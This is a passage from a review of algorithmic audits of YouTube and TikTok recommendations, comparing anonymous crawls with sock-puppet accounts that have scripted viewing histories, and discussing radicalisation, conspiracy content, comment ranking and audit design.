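The paper's main evidence of radicalisation came from 72 million comments. Roughly 40% of the people who commented on Alt-right videos in 2018 had, in some earlier year, commented only on videos from the two milder groups. This suggests that many people moved towards more extreme channels, but not that recommendations led them there. Ribeiro and colleagues declined to make bold claims about the recommender's role, partly because personalisation "could reveal a completely different picture".

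### The dispute over *Algorithmic Extremism*

Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019), in *Algorithmic Extremism*, concluded that YouTube's algorithm "actively discourages" viewers from visiting extremist content. They labelled 816 channels by political outlook. Nearly all had more than 10,000 subscribers, and more than 30% of each channel's content was about US politics or culture. Every day, a program visited YouTube anonymously and collected the recommendations shown with the channels' videos.

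Only YouTube knows how often it displays each recommendation, so Ledwich and Zaitsev estimated the number. They took the share of video A's recommendations that pointed to video B and multiplied it by A's views, then by ten, assuming each viewer saw ten recommendations. For example, if 5 of the 20 recommendations collected beside a video with 1,000 views pointed to B, the estimate would be 5/20 × 1,000 × 10 = 2,500 impressions. They added up these figures to estimate the flow between categories of channels.

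The net flow of recommendations ran towards large media outlets. Viewers of conspiracy channels received 5.5 million more recommendations for partisan right-wing channels, mainly Fox News, than viewers of those channels received for conspiracy channels. White-nationalist and conspiracy channels received almost no recommendations. Ledwich and Zaitsev found partial support for the claim that recommendations keep viewers among similar channels, but the effect was strongest for mainstream channels. For centre-left mainstream channels, 51% of recommendations led to other channels of that kind. Ledwich and Zaitsev placed the responsibility for radical content on its creators and viewers.

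A large net flow can hide a smaller flow in the opposite direction. Centre-left mainstream channels had 22 million views a day, or 220 million impressions by this method. If 0.1% of those impressions were for conspiracy videos, mainstream viewers would receive 220,000 such recommendations a day.

A more serious weakness is that the calculation applies an anonymous visitor's recommendations to everyone's views, including those of logged-in users with years of history. Ledwich and Zaitsev accepted that a logged-in user's list might differ, but did not expect it to differ drastically. They relied on a paper by YouTube engineers that describes the system. They thought it would be counter-intuitive for YouTube to use vastly different criteria for anonymous and logged-in users, given how hard such a system is to build.

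In the blog post *A critique of “Algorithmic Extremism”*, McCann objected that the study's data covered only new users with no viewing history, and rewrote the abstract to limit its conclusions to them. McCann pointed out that the YouTube engineers' paper mentions personalised recommendations based on watch history, demographics, time and location. An earlier YouTube paper also describes using people's past activity.

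McCann is right that the conclusion goes beyond the data. A system can apply the same criteria to everyone and still produce very different lists, just as one tax formula produces different bills for different incomes. But McCann is wrong that only one paragraph in the paper expresses doubt. Ledwich and Zaitsev also call anonymity their main limitation, and say they have casually observed recommendations becoming more specific to the viewer with each video. They still drew a general conclusion about YouTube's algorithm. McCann, however, offers no evidence that logged-in users receive more extreme recommendations. Testing that required accounts with an established profile.

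### Why two anonymous crawls disagreed

Researchers still cite the two studies as conflicting. Personalisation can't explain the disagreement, because neither study used profiles. *Recommender systems and the amplification of extremist content* notes that both studies listed the lack of profiles as a limitation.

Much of the conflict comes from what the researchers counted. Ribeiro and colleagues asked whether a viewer could reach extreme channels by following recommendations, while Ledwich and Zaitsev asked where most recommendations lead. A 4% chance of reaching the Alt-right within five clicks is compatible with a large net flow towards Fox News. The 4% also comes from channel recommendations, whereas Ledwich and Zaitsev studied video recommendations. Ribeiro and colleagues found the Alt-right almost impossible to reach through video recommendations, which is close to Ledwich and Zaitsev's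 finding that white-nationalist channels received almost no recommendations.

The results also depend on which channels count as "extreme". *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022) summarises both studies by the share of recommendation pathways that led from moderate to extreme channels. It gives about 5% for Ribeiro and colleagues and 16% for Ledwich and Zaitsev, even though it was Ledwich and Zaitsev who cleared YouTube. But 11 of those 16 percentage points were pathways to the left, which Ribeiro and colleagues did not study. The other 5 points were pathways to the right, which matches the figure for Ribeiro and colleagues, although the two teams classified channels differently.

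Ledwich and Zaitsev also objected to the use of comments as evidence, because few viewers comment and a comment need not express agreement. Ribeiro and colleagues had checked 900 comments and found only five that criticised the video. This largely answers the objection about agreement, but it does not show that commenters resemble the much larger number of viewers who never comment.

*YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* argues that both crawls probably underestimate how often recommendations lead to extreme channels, because a real user's viewing feeds back into later recommendations. This is plausible, but the crawls can't test it.

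### Change over time

Crawls are better suited to measuring change, because user history is missing on every date. Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020), in *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*, used a crawl to check a claim by YouTube. In January 2019 the company announced that it would recommend fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways. It later reported that watch time from recommendations of such videos had fallen by over 50% by June and by 70% by December.

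From October 2018 to February 2020, the researchers' program opened the newest video on each of more than 1,000 news and information channels every day and recorded the first 20 watch-next recommendations. It used US internet addresses and no cookies. At the time, YouTube labelled suggestions based on a user's viewing history "recommended for you", and the program received none of these. The researchers kept each day's 1,000 most recommended videos and analysed more than 8 million recommendations in all.

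A classifier trained on about 1,100 labelled videos estimated, from a video's text and comments, how likely it was to promote a conspiracy theory. The count of conspiratorial recommendations included only videos that scored above 0.5 and weighted each by its score, so 100 recommendations of a video with a score of 0.7 counted as 70. In a test on 340 other videos, 78% of those the classifier flagged were conspiratorial, and it found 86% of the conspiratorial ones.

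The conspiratorial share peaked at almost 10% in late 2018 and briefly fell to 3% around the start of June 2019, before rising again. The researchers also calculated the share with more weight given to recommendations beside popular videos. With this weighting, conspiratorial recommendations were only 40% less common at the end of the study than when YouTube announced its measures.

YouTube's 70% and the researchers' 40% can both be correct. YouTube measured the viewing time of its users, many of whom had histories, while the crawl counted recommendations to a viewer with no history. Faddoul and colleagues acknowledge that personalised recommendations may have changed at a different pace.

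Faddoul and colleagues also infer from the daily data that YouTube made the change mostly by selecting channels. Ten channels accounted for more than 20% of conspiratorial recommendations before April 2019 and less than 0.5% afterwards, while the share of five others, including Fox News and the Science Channel, rose from less than 0.5% to 25%. The researchers found few conspiratorial recommendations on the topics that YouTube had named in its announcement, such as the flat earth and 9/11, and none about the coronavirus. The timing of the fall is weak evidence that YouTube caused it, since the supply of conspiracy videos may also have changed, but the near-disappearance of ten prominent channels is hard to explain without a decision by YouTube.

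### Narrowing without personal data

Faddoul and colleagues also found that the higher a video's conspiracy score, the larger the conspiratorial share of the recommendations beside it, although this effect weakened during the study. They called this a filter bubble, but it was not one in the sense used here, because YouTube had no viewing history to adapt to and could respond only to the current video. A viewer who followed the recommendations could still end up with a narrow selection.

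Roth, Mazières and Menezes (2020), in *Tubes and bubbles topological confinement of YouTube recommendations*, studied this kind of narrowing across many subjects. They started from a varied set of videos, collected the recommendations shown beside each, then the recommendations beside those, and so on. According to the news agency IANS, they used a thousand starting videos and examined half a million recommendations. In the resulting network, each video is a point and each recommendation is a link from one video to another.

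Confinement means that the links keep leading back to the same or similar videos. If each video has 20 suggestions and no video appears twice, a viewer can reach 20 + 400 + 8,000 = 8,420 videos within three clicks, but might reach only 50 if the same videos keep appearing in the suggestions.

Roth and colleagues found that YouTube's non-personalised recommendations often tend towards confinement, whether measured by links, topics or time. The most confined networks formed around the videos with the largest audiences, so confinement is not limited to obscure or extreme videos. *Tubes and Bubbles*, a summary from Centre Marc Bloch, the Berlin institute where the researchers worked, contrasts these findings with several earlier studies, which found that recommendation algorithms contribute little to confinement and sometimes help people discover new things.

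Brookings' *How YouTube helps form homogeneous online communities* mapped the recommendations between channels and concluded that algorithms can learn to promote extremist content even without personalisation, and that the debate about filter bubbles may therefore be a distraction.

A network of links shows that a recommender can offer a narrow selection without any data about the viewer. Switching off profiling, as Article 38 allows users to do, would therefore not necessarily widen what they see. The network can't show how many people stay within a cluster, since viewers can search for something else or stop watching.

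## What accounts with a built profile have shown

Auditors build accounts with chosen viewing histories to find out how a platform adapts to what someone watches. Because they decide which account gets which history, they can attribute differences between accounts to those histories when the differences exceed noise.

### Building and checking a profile

In an audit that uses accounts with a built profile, the auditor chooses the profile, trains the accounts, checks that the platform has detected the profile, records the output, and compares it with a control.

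The profile should differ from its comparison only in the trait the auditor wants to study. Yan and Wu (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections*, compared accounts with left-leaning and right-leaning interests. They trained each side on five TikTok channels, paired across the two sides by type and, where possible, by number of followers. For example, they paired Kamala Harris's channel with Donald Trump's, and CNN's with Fox News's. Without such pairs, a difference between the accounts might reflect the channels' popularity instead of their politics. Some pairs still had very different numbers of followers. MSNBC had 3.9 million, while its counterpart, Newsmax, had 162,100.

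Training an account does not always personalise its recommendations. In a pilot, Yan and Wu had accounts passively watch many partisan election videos, but TikTok's recommendations did not become noticeably partisan. They then had each account search for a channel by name and watch ten of its videos before moving on to the next, at 50 videos a day for three days. They avoided likes and follows because these would have inflated numbers that real users see. The accounts in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) gave stronger signals by searching for a topic, watching 25 videos about it in full, and liking and bookmarking each one.

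Platforms also make it hard to create accounts. For the YouTube audit in *Accounting for Personalization in Personalization Algorithms*, Schellingerhout, Beraldo and Marx (2025) needed 20 Google accounts, and Google required a phone number for each. They ordered ten prepaid SIM cards, and Google blocked each card after two or three accounts. In *Auditing YouTube's Recommendation Algorithm for Misinformation Filter Bubbles*, Srba, Moro and colleagues (2022) instead reused their accounts, deleting the history after every run. They had found no trace of a deleted history in YouTube's recommendations in a small test.

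An auditor can check whether an account's training has worked by examining its feed. On TikTok, doing so may alter the profile, because videos start playing as soon as they load. Yan and Wu's program therefore requested the feed, noted which videos TikTok had selected, and closed the session before any could play. It collected about 60 videos per account. An account passed if more than 35% of its videos were political and more of them matched its assigned side than the other side.

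Of the 20 accounts, 17 passed, four of them only after extra training. On average, the left-leaning accounts received 45% left-leaning videos and 5% right-leaning ones, and the right-leaning accounts received 41% right-leaning and 6% left-leaning. These averages exclude the accounts that failed, so they probably overstate the effect of the training. This matters little for Yan and Wu's question, because they used the feed only to select accounts and then studied comments. Auditors who want to measure the feed can't discard accounts whose feed did not change, since those accounts are part of the result.

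The control may be a fresh account or one trained the opposite way. Some auditors compare an account with its own earlier output, but then the difference also reflects any other changes on the platform in the meantime.

### How strongly recommendations follow a history

*Recommender systems and the amplification of extremist content* reports an early audit of this kind, from January and February 2019. The researchers created three YouTube accounts and subscribed each to the same ten far-right and ten apolitical channels. For the first week, the accounts opened the homepage twice a day and watched nothing. After that, one account watched seven far-right videos and three apolitical ones at each visit, another watched three far-right and seven apolitical, and the third continued to watch nothing.

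Two researchers sorted the recommended videos into three levels. "Extreme" videos justified violence or dehumanised a group, "fringe" videos were radical without justifying violence, and the rest were "moderate". YouTube became twice as likely to show extreme videos to the account that mostly watched far-right channels, and 1.39 times as likely to show it fringe videos. The other two accounts were about three times less likely to get extreme videos. YouTube also placed extreme videos higher than moderate ones on the far-right account's homepage, at median positions of 5 and 10 out of 18.

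The same design on Reddit produced no significant increase in extreme posts. But only 30 of the 2,100 posts the researchers collected were extreme, so the test could have missed a modest effect. On Gab, a small network popular with the far right, they compared the "popular" and "controversial" timelines with the "latest" one and found no promotion of extreme posts. Because they trained no accounts on Gab, this result concerns ranking and not personalisation.

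The weakness of the YouTube result is that the researchers had only one account for each history, and so no control pair.

Schellingerhout and colleagues used 20 accounts, five for each of four ways of watching. In the first week of May 2021, each account watched 15 videos while logged in. To resemble real viewers, the accounts watched 55% of each video on average, with some random variation. After every video, a program recorded the first 20 recommendations on the account's homepage, 6,000 in all. The researchers used a classifier to label which of these were conspiracy videos.

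The baseline accounts watched randomly chosen videos that were not about conspiracies, and the "random" accounts watched randomly chosen conspiracy videos. The "watch-next" and "homepage" accounts started with one random conspiracy video and the four most similar ones in the researchers' dataset. From the sixth video on, they chose from YouTube's recommendations and always took the one most likely to be a conspiracy video. The watch-next accounts chose from the 20 suggestions beside the current video, which depend partly on that video and partly on the user's history. The homepage accounts chose from their 20 homepage recommendations, which are more personalised.

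| Strategy | Conspiracy recommendations compared with the baseline | Difference from the baseline in average share (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.8 times | 18.7 |
| Watch-next | 4.8 times | 25.1 |
| Homepage | 6.3 times | 35.5 |

These figures imply that conspiracy videos made up about 7% of the recommendations for the baseline accounts, 25% for the random accounts, 32% for the watch-next accounts and 42% for the homepage accounts. All three groups that watched conspiracy videos differed significantly from the baseline.

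The ratios suggest that the effect grows as accounts rely more on personalised recommendations, but the evidence is weak. The only significant difference among the three groups was between the random and homepage accounts, and it was barely significant (p = 0.041). Schellingerhout and colleagues attribute this weakness to the small number of accounts and the large variation among those that followed recommendations, and draw no firm conclusion.

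The groups differed in their viewing histories as well as their use of recommendations. The random accounts might watch a video about the moon landing and then one about vaccines, whereas the watch-next and homepage accounts began with five similar videos. YouTube may have responded more strongly to these more consistent histories, which probably explains part of the early rise. The watch-next and homepage accounts were both significantly above the baseline after four videos, before they had followed any recommendations. The random accounts needed six videos to stay above it.

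After that, the watch-next and homepage accounts diverged. On the homepage accounts, the share of conspiracy videos reached 58% after seven videos and then stayed between 46% and 60%. On the watch-next accounts, it peaked at 46% after nine videos and settled at around 35%. At the tenth video, the homepage accounts received almost 17 times as many conspiracy recommendations as the baseline accounts. The five baseline accounts had only about three such videos among their 100 recommendations, so two or three more would have roughly halved the ratio.

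The classifier adds some uncertainty. It was trained on channels that people had labelled as conspiracy channels or not, and every video took its channel's label, so an ordinary video on a conspiracy channel counted as a conspiracy video. Schellingerhout and colleagues argue that such errors would affect all groups alike. That may not be quite true, because the program that chose videos for the accounts and the one that counted the results were trained on the same labels and so probably made similar errors. If both misclassified history documentaries as conspiracy videos, an account would watch documentaries, YouTube would recommend more of them, and the measured conspiracy share would rise. This may have inflated the differences from the baseline, but they are too large for it to explain all of them.

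### Entering and leaving a misinformation bubble

In a second experiment, Schellingerhout and colleagues had the 15 accounts with a conspiracy history watch 15 videos that were not about conspiracies. The share of conspiracy recommendations fell slowly, and at most points it was still significantly above the baseline. They conclude that the pattern is much harder to reverse than to create.

Much of this asymmetry would arise even if YouTube gave every video in an account's history the same weight. After a new account watches four conspiracy videos, they make up its whole history. If an account with 15 conspiracy videos then watches four non-conspiracy videos, conspiracy videos still make up 79% of its history. After 15 non-conspiracy videos, they make up half. The experiment shows that YouTube does not quickly drop an old interest, but not that it drops conspiracy videos more slowly than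 other subjects. To test that, the researchers would have needed accounts that switched away from another subject, such as gardening.

Srba and colleagues had their accounts watch for longer. In March 2021, each account watched 40 videos that promoted one piece of misinformation and then 40 that debunked it. The videos covered five topics: conspiracy theories about the 11 September attacks, the moon landing and "chemtrails" (supposed chemicals in aircraft trails), the flat earth, and claims that vaccines are harmful. In a preliminary test, identical runs shared only about 70% of their recommended videos, so the researchers ran the whole sequence ten times for each topic. *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube* (Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, covered search results and watch-next suggestions, and the later version added the homepage.

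The researchers labelled 2,914 videos by hand, and a classifier labelled most of the rest, including most of those on the homepage. The table gives the average make-up of the first ten homepage recommendations at the start, after the 40 promoting videos, and after the 40 debunking videos.

| Topic | Promoting misinformation | Debunking misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| 11 September | 3% → 19% → 15% | 18% → 16% → 15% |
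| Chemtrails | 2% → 10% → 1% | 26% → 16% → 41% |
| Flat earth | 2% → 10% → 4% | 12% → 16% → 41% |
| Moon landing | 2% → 2% → 2% | 16% → 18% → 36% |
| Vaccines | 4% → 10% → 3% | 25% → 36% → 57% |

To test these changes, Srba and colleagues scored each promoting video 1, each debunking video −1 and all others 0, and averaged the scores. In the first phase, the average became significantly worse for only two topics, the 11 September attacks and chemtrails. In the second phase, it improved for every topic except the 11 September attacks. The smallest percentages in the table are unreliable because, in a test, the classifier mistook 4% of neutral videos and 9% of debunking videos for promoting ones, so a share of 2% may consist entirely of errors.

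By the end, more than half of the homepage recommendations for the vaccine accounts were debunking videos. The improved score means these users would see less misinformation, but their feeds may be no more varied than before.

The watch-next suggestions changed more sharply. For the 11 September attacks, the share of promoting videos rose from 14% to 43%, then fell to 13%. For most topics, the score improved suddenly after the first debunking video. Srba and colleagues infer that recommendations depend strongly on what the user has just watched.

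Part of this change in the watch-next suggestions probably reflects the video on screen rather than personalisation. The rise in the first phase is better evidence that viewing history has an effect, because the accounts were watching promoting videos at both its start and its end. The homepage has no current video, so the sudden change there suggests that YouTube gives extra weight to recent viewing.

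In search results, by contrast, the researchers found no increase in misinformation after the promoting phase. They repeated five queries, such as "9/11 conspiracy", after every second video, and an account with a long history of conspiracy videos got much the same results as it had at the start. Hannak and colleagues similarly found that history had a small effect on Google Search results.

The two audits ran for different lengths of time and used different videos, which may explain why they seem to disagree about how hard it is to leave a bubble. Srba and colleagues report that debunking recommendations jumped at once, while those promoting misinformation disappeared gradually over 40 videos. Schellingerhout and colleagues stopped after 15 videos, and their accounts switched to videos on unrelated subjects instead of debunking videos. A video debunking the flat earth probably gives YouTube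 more information about how to replace flat-earth recommendations than a video about football does. Hosseinmardi and colleagues later used real users' histories to measure directly how long earlier viewing continues to affect YouTube's recommendations.

Srba and colleagues also repeated part of the 2019 audit by Hussein and colleagues, using the same topics and many of the same videos. They expected less misinformation, because YouTube had promised to reduce it, but found no significant improvement overall. Among the top watch-next suggestions for vaccines, the share of videos promoting misinformation rose from 1% to 8%, and the share debunking it fell from 29% to 9%. For the moon landing, the debunking share rose from 23% to 40%. An outside auditor can't tell how much of the difference came from changes to YouTube's software and how much from new videos. For example, some of the results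 for "chemtrails" were about a new Lana Del Rey song with that word in its title.

### Different topics on TikTok

In September 2025, Pecher and colleagues tested whether TikTok treats all interests alike. Each account simulated a user interested in US politics, vaccines, climate change or the flat earth, and took one side, for or against. The accounts scrolled the For You feed for about an hour a day for 15 days, from US internet addresses. The researchers used the language model GPT-4.1 to classify whether each video matched the account's interests, based on the video's description and a transcript of its sound. If it matched, the account watched, liked and bookmarked the video. If not, the account moved on after one or two seconds.

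All these accounts also had cooking as a neutral interest. Half of them, 32 accounts, first watched 25 cooking videos and then 25 on their polarising topic. About 70% of their feed soon matched their interests, but nearly all of those videos were about cooking. After three days, the researchers had these accounts watch another 25 videos on their polarising topic, but this had hardly any effect. Of the polarising topics, only US politics kept a small place in the feed.

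The other 32 accounts began with the polarising topic alone, but also watched cooking videos whenever TikTok offered them. Over the 15 days, the eight US politics accounts received 5,117 political videos, while the eight flat-earth accounts received 735 videos on their topic, the vaccine accounts 126, and the climate change accounts six. Politics kept a stable share of the feed, alongside about 25% cooking, but cooking gradually replaced the other three topics.

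Pecher and colleagues consider it unlikely that popularity alone explains the difference, since hashtags about vaccines are about as common on TikTok as those about US politics. When the researchers prepared their search terms, TikTok often returned a notice that a topic was unavailable, especially for climate change, which points to a deliberate policy.

However, the design can't distinguish such a policy from a feedback loop, because accounts could only like what TikTok offered them. The climate accounts were offered almost no climate videos, so they had almost nothing to like except cooking videos, and each like probably brought more of them. Accounts that skipped cooking videos would have shown whether climate videos remained rare without that competition. Checking profiles by their feeds is also risky. Under a rule like Yan and Wu's, the researchers would have discarded the climate accounts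 as badly trained and lost the audit's most surprising result.

Within a topic, TikTok mostly recommended videos from the side an account had already watched. Accounts that had watched videos for or against right-wing politics continued to receive mainly videos from the same side, with no drift towards either side over time. The results for flat earth and vaccines were less consistent. Accounts that had watched videos debunking the flat earth received only about eight videos on the topic in 15 days, and those that had watched anti-vaccine videos received about two, too few for any conclusion about drift.

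In January 2026, Pecher and colleagues ran four more accounts, which watched equal numbers of videos from both political sides and kept reacting to both. These accounts received far more videos against right-wing politics than for it. On a scale from −1 (all against) to 1 (all for), their feeds moved from about −0.7 to −0.8 in nine days. Earlier audits had found that TikTok favoured right-leaning content, and the researchers suggest that political events in the US during their own audit may explain the difference. The audit used only four accounts and did not count how many new videos each side was posting, so it can't show whether TikTok favoured one side or had more videos from that side to recommend.

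### Differences between groups and within them

Platforms can also personalise the order of comments. TikTok's website shows only five or six comments at a time, and users can't switch to chronological order, so the ranking determines which opinions most people see first. In April 2025, Yan and Wu had their 17 validated accounts and five fresh accounts open the same 65 videos about the 2024 US presidential election. The videos came from politically neutral channels and had many comments from both sides. A program recorded the first 50 comments each account saw, and the main analysis used the first ten.

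The accounts saw almost the same comments. For every video, the average Jaccard distance (1 minus the Jaccard overlap) was below 0.08. Two lists of ten that share nine comments have a distance of 0.18, so more than half of the pairs of accounts must have seen the same ten.

Yan and Wu calculated the edit distance between the lists of every pair of accounts to find out whether the order differed. The 22 accounts formed 231 pairs for each video: 74 from the same group, which served as controls, and 157 from different groups.

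They then used a test called analysis of similarities. It ranks all pairs from the most alike to the least alike, and compares the average rank of pairs from different groups with that of pairs from the same group:

R = (average rank between groups − average rank within groups) ÷ (N(N − 1)/4),

where N is the number of accounts. Suppose there are two left-leaning and two right-leaning accounts, which form six pairs. If the two same-side pairs are the most alike, they have ranks 1 and 2, with an average of 1.5. The four mixed pairs have ranks 3 to 6, with an average of 4.5. The divisor is 4 × 3/4 = 3, so R = (4.5 − 1.5)/3 = 1, the highest possible value. If accounts on opposite sides differ no more than accounts on the same side, R is around 0. To see how easily chance could produce a given value, Yan and Wu reshuffled the lists among the groups 1,000 times.

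R was close to 0 for most videos but above 0.25 for more than a quarter of them. On at least 14 of the 65 videos, the groups differed by more than chance would produce one time in a hundred. Chance alone would produce about one such video, so TikTok seems to personalise the order of comments on some videos. Left-leaning and right-leaning accounts differed most from each other on videos where one side dominated the comments. Both differed more from the fresh accounts on videos with many comments, a few of which had most of the likes.

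It is much less clear whether TikTok moves comments that a user would agree with to the top. Yan and Wu looked at the 14 videos with the strongest effects, but on nine, nearly all the partisan comments came from one side, which left little room to favour the other. The other five videos all came from the channel C-SPAN. On one of these, left-leaning accounts were more likely than right-leaning accounts to see a left-leaning comment in fourth place, and on another they were less likely to. Right-leaning comments followed a more consistent pattern, and tended to appear higher for right-leaning accounts.

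Yan and Wu call this evidence exploratory, and it is weak. They ran 100 tests, covering ten positions on five videos for two kinds of comment. At the usual 5% threshold, about five would be significant even if politics had no effect on how TikTok orders comments. But their accounts never liked, followed or commented, so TikTok may reorder comments more for users who do.

### Scripted histories and real users

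These audits provide good evidence that a particular history changed a platform's output at a particular time. The effect on an actual user's feed may be much smaller, because most people have more than one ordinary interest. Schellingerhout and colleagues point out that their accounts had no other interests, which might explain why YouTube's recommendations changed so fast and stayed changed. The cooking accounts on TikTok support this explanation, since one ordinary interest was enough to push vaccines, climate change and the flat earth almost entirely out of the feed.

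Ribeiro, whose crawl of YouTube found few routes to the far right through video recommendations, made a similar objection to another audit that used automated accounts. In Tech Policy Press' *New Study Suggests Rightwing Bias in YouTube Recommendation Algorithm*, Ribeiro noted that the researchers had not used real users' histories and that real people do not blindly follow recommendations. It was therefore unclear how far the results applied to real users.

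An auditor also cannot work out from such accounts how common an effect is. Suppose conspiracy videos make up 42% of the homepage for people who watch a lot of them, as they did for Schellingerhout and colleagues' homepage accounts, and 7% for everyone else. If one user in a hundred watches a lot of them, the average share across all users is 7.35%. If one in ten does, it is 10.5%. The audit would give the same result in both cases, because the researchers decided how many accounts to train.

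Researchers also can't tell from the 42% whether YouTube recommends more conspiracy videos than its users want, because a scripted account has no preferences. The same 15 videos could be the history of a convinced viewer who would choose even more conspiracy videos, or of a curious viewer who wants no more.

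## How browser automation blurred the two designs

Collecting a platform's output and imitating a user once required different tools. A researcher who only wanted data could write a program that requested one web address after another and saved the responses. Imitating a user took software that could log in, watch and click. Auditors now use automated browsers for both jobs, so readers can no longer tell from the tool which design an audit used.

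### What an automated browser adds

A data request is a single exchange in which a program sends an address and the server returns text. The program then extracts a list from the text. By default, the program does not play videos, run the page's code or keep cookies, the small records that a site stores in a browser to recognise that browser later.

With a tool such as Selenium, a script can operate a real copy of Firefox or Chrome. The script opens a page, waits for it to load, scrolls, pauses and clicks, while the browser stores the site's cookies and sends them back on the next visit.

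Auditors adopted browser automation largely because many recommendations appear only when a page runs in a browser. In *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube’s Recommendation Systems*, Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024) used YouTube's API wherever possible, but it did not provide recommendations, so they needed a full browser to collect them. YouTube kept adding suggestions as they scrolled, and they collected at least 40 beside each video.

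An automated browser also gives the platform data it can use to personalise recommendations. Cookies link one visit to the next, and the platform may count a video as watched even if it played only because the script opened its page. The scripts for the two kinds of scrape may differ by a few lines of code. A non-personalised scrape clears the browser before every page, while a personalised one might first open ten videos on one subject and keep the cookies.

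### How a neutral crawl builds a history

Suppose an auditor wants to know where YouTube's recommendations lead a visitor without an account. The auditor's script opens a video in an empty browser, records the suggestions, opens the first one, and repeats this until it has followed ten recommendations.

1. On the starting video, YouTube has no history to use. The suggestions can depend only on that video and on circumstances such as location, language and time.
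2. On the first recommended video, the browser returns the cookies that it received a moment earlier. The suggestions can now depend on the new video and on the starting video.
3. On the second recommended video, two earlier videos can affect the suggestions.
4. By the tenth, the browser has a history of ten videos, all of which follow from the starting video and the rule for choosing the next one.

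Only the first of the auditor's eleven lists came from a visitor with no history. Ten videos are easily enough to change the recommendations, since the logged-out browsers that watched children's channels received a very different YouTube homepage after three videos.

An auditor who repeats the crawl from 50 starting videos collects 550 lists. If the script never clears its cookies, only one list is free of history. Clearing them before each new start gives 50 lists free of history, and clearing them before every page gives 550. Visiting the starting videos in random order, as Ribeiro and colleagues did with channels, prevents earlier visits from favouring one group but does not remove their influence.

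Clearing the cookies before every page also changes what the auditor measures. The results then describe how YouTube links its videos rather than what one visitor would see during a session. To separate the two, an auditor can keep the cookies in the crawling browser and open each video at the same moment in a second, empty browser. Any difference between the two lists of recommendations beyond noise comes from the crawl's history.

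The same problem prevents a crawler from exploring every branch of YouTube's recommendations. Chandio and colleagues explain that a browser can't go back to try another suggestion without adding to its history. Each route therefore needs its own browser. With 40 suggestions per video and ten steps, there are 40¹⁰ routes, or about ten quadrillion, of which they followed five.

### Which actions TikTok responds to

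On TikTok, a script can create a history just by scrolling. In *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok*, Boeker and Urman (2022) tested which actions change the For You feed by running pairs of new accounts through automated Chrome browsers in the summer of 2021. In each pair, one account performed an action, such as liking certain posts, while the other only scrolled past the same number of posts at the same speed. Most pairs ran about 20 times, twice a day.

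The researchers also ran 11 experiments in which both twins only scrolled. The twins saw different posts 69.74% of the time when each account scrolled through about 90 posts, and 66.17% of the time with about 150. Without a control pair, an auditor could easily mistake this noise for personalisation.

Because the noise was so high, Boeker and Urman checked whether the twins' feeds diverged faster when one account was active than when both were idle.

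- Following had the strongest effect, even though the active account followed only one randomly chosen creator every other session.
- Viewing time came second. The accounts watched selected videos for anything from a quarter of their length to four times through.
- Liking came third, only just behind viewing time. Likes had more effect when the account chose posts by hashtag, creator or sound than when it chose them at random.

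The paper's abstract ranks liking ahead of viewing time, but its results section gives the order above. The two effects were nearly equal, so the evidence does not support a firm ranking.

The results for viewing time also depend on the measure. An account that watched only 25% of each selected video diverged from its twin faster than one that watched 75%. But judging by hashtags, the posts in the 75% account's feed became similar to one another faster. Boeker and Urman conclude that longer viewing has a stronger influence. One of their explanations for the faster divergence at 25% is that TikTok may assume users decide whether they like a video within its first quarter, so further viewing no longer matters.

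Location mattered more than the language setting. The feeds of two accounts in the United States had more posts in common than those of an American and a Canadian account, although all of them used English. Accounts in the United States mostly received English videos even when the researchers set the language to German or Spanish.

Even idle accounts may not provide a neutral scrape. In the longer sessions, the feeds of accounts that liked posts diverged from those of their twins no faster than the feeds of idle accounts diverged from each other. Boeker and Urman suggest that TikTok may try to infer interests even from a user who only scrolls. They also excluded several runs in which a script got stuck on one post, because TikTok might have treated the delay as a sign of interest. A slow connection could cause a similar problem in an audit that is meant to be neutral.

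Boeker and Urman's experiments have weaknesses. The differences between feeds sometimes dropped suddenly, usually around a weekend. Boeker and Urman assumed that software updates caused the drops and smoothed them out, but could not confirm this. TikTok has also changed since 2021. In Yan and Wu's later pilot, accounts watched many election videos without their feeds becoming noticeably partisan, so viewing alone does not always produce a profile that an auditor can see.

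### Which settings matter on YouTube

To find out which shortcuts auditors can take without changing their results, Chandio and colleagues ran sets of crawls that differed in only one setting. Shortcuts are useful because accounts cost money and watching long videos to the end can take thousands of hours of machine time.

Each automated user first watched 32 training videos. The "niche" set came from Reddit forums about subjects such as the flat earth and climate scepticism, and averaged 25,000 views per video. The "mainstream" set consisted of popular videos on the same subjects, such as ones debunking the flat earth, and averaged 5.9 million views per video. The user then opened a starting video, which was either niche (7,100 views) or mainstream (3.8 million), and followed recommendations for ten steps.

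Five identically trained users did this in parallel. One always took the first suggestion, one always took the last, and three took routes in between. The researchers combined the users' records into a "tree" of recommendations and collected at least four trees for each setting.

The researchers synchronised the crawls so that users with different settings reached the same position in their trees within a few seconds of each other. All crawls ran from one location and connected to YouTube servers in the same region. To find the effect of a setting, the researchers measured the difference between trees with different settings and subtracted the difference between trees with the same setting, following the same logic as a control pair.

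They compared the trees by the average number of views of the recommended videos, the diversity of channels, and the similarity of their titles and descriptions. In the table, an effect on views is statistically significant if its 95% interval excludes zero. The last two columns give the results of the same test for channel diversity and content similarity.

| Settings compared | Average views (millions) | Effect on views (millions), with 95% interval | Channel diversity | Content |
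|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream or niche training, mainstream start | 7.15, 4.94 | 0.84 (0.34 to 1.33) | No effect found | No effect found |
| Mainstream or niche training, niche start | 4.32, 1.80 | 1.82 (1.46 to 2.19) | No effect found | Significant |
| Mainstream or niche start, mainstream training | 10.71, 7.78 | 1.51 (0.73 to 2.31) | No effect found | Significant |
| Mainstream or niche start, niche training | 4.93, 1.72 | 2.87 (2.68 to 3.05) | Significant | Significant |
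| Logged in or cookies only | 9.20, 7.72 | 0.05 (−0.90 to 0.99) | No effect found | No effect found |
| History cleared or kept | 12.34, 8.47 | 2.65 (1.82 to 3.46) | No effect found | Significant |
| Watching 100% or 50% | 7.69, 7.84 | −0.29 (−0.86 to 0.28) | No effect found | No effect found |
| Watching 50% or 25% | 12.13, 9.55 | −1.03 (−3.52 to 1.53) | No effect found | No effect found |
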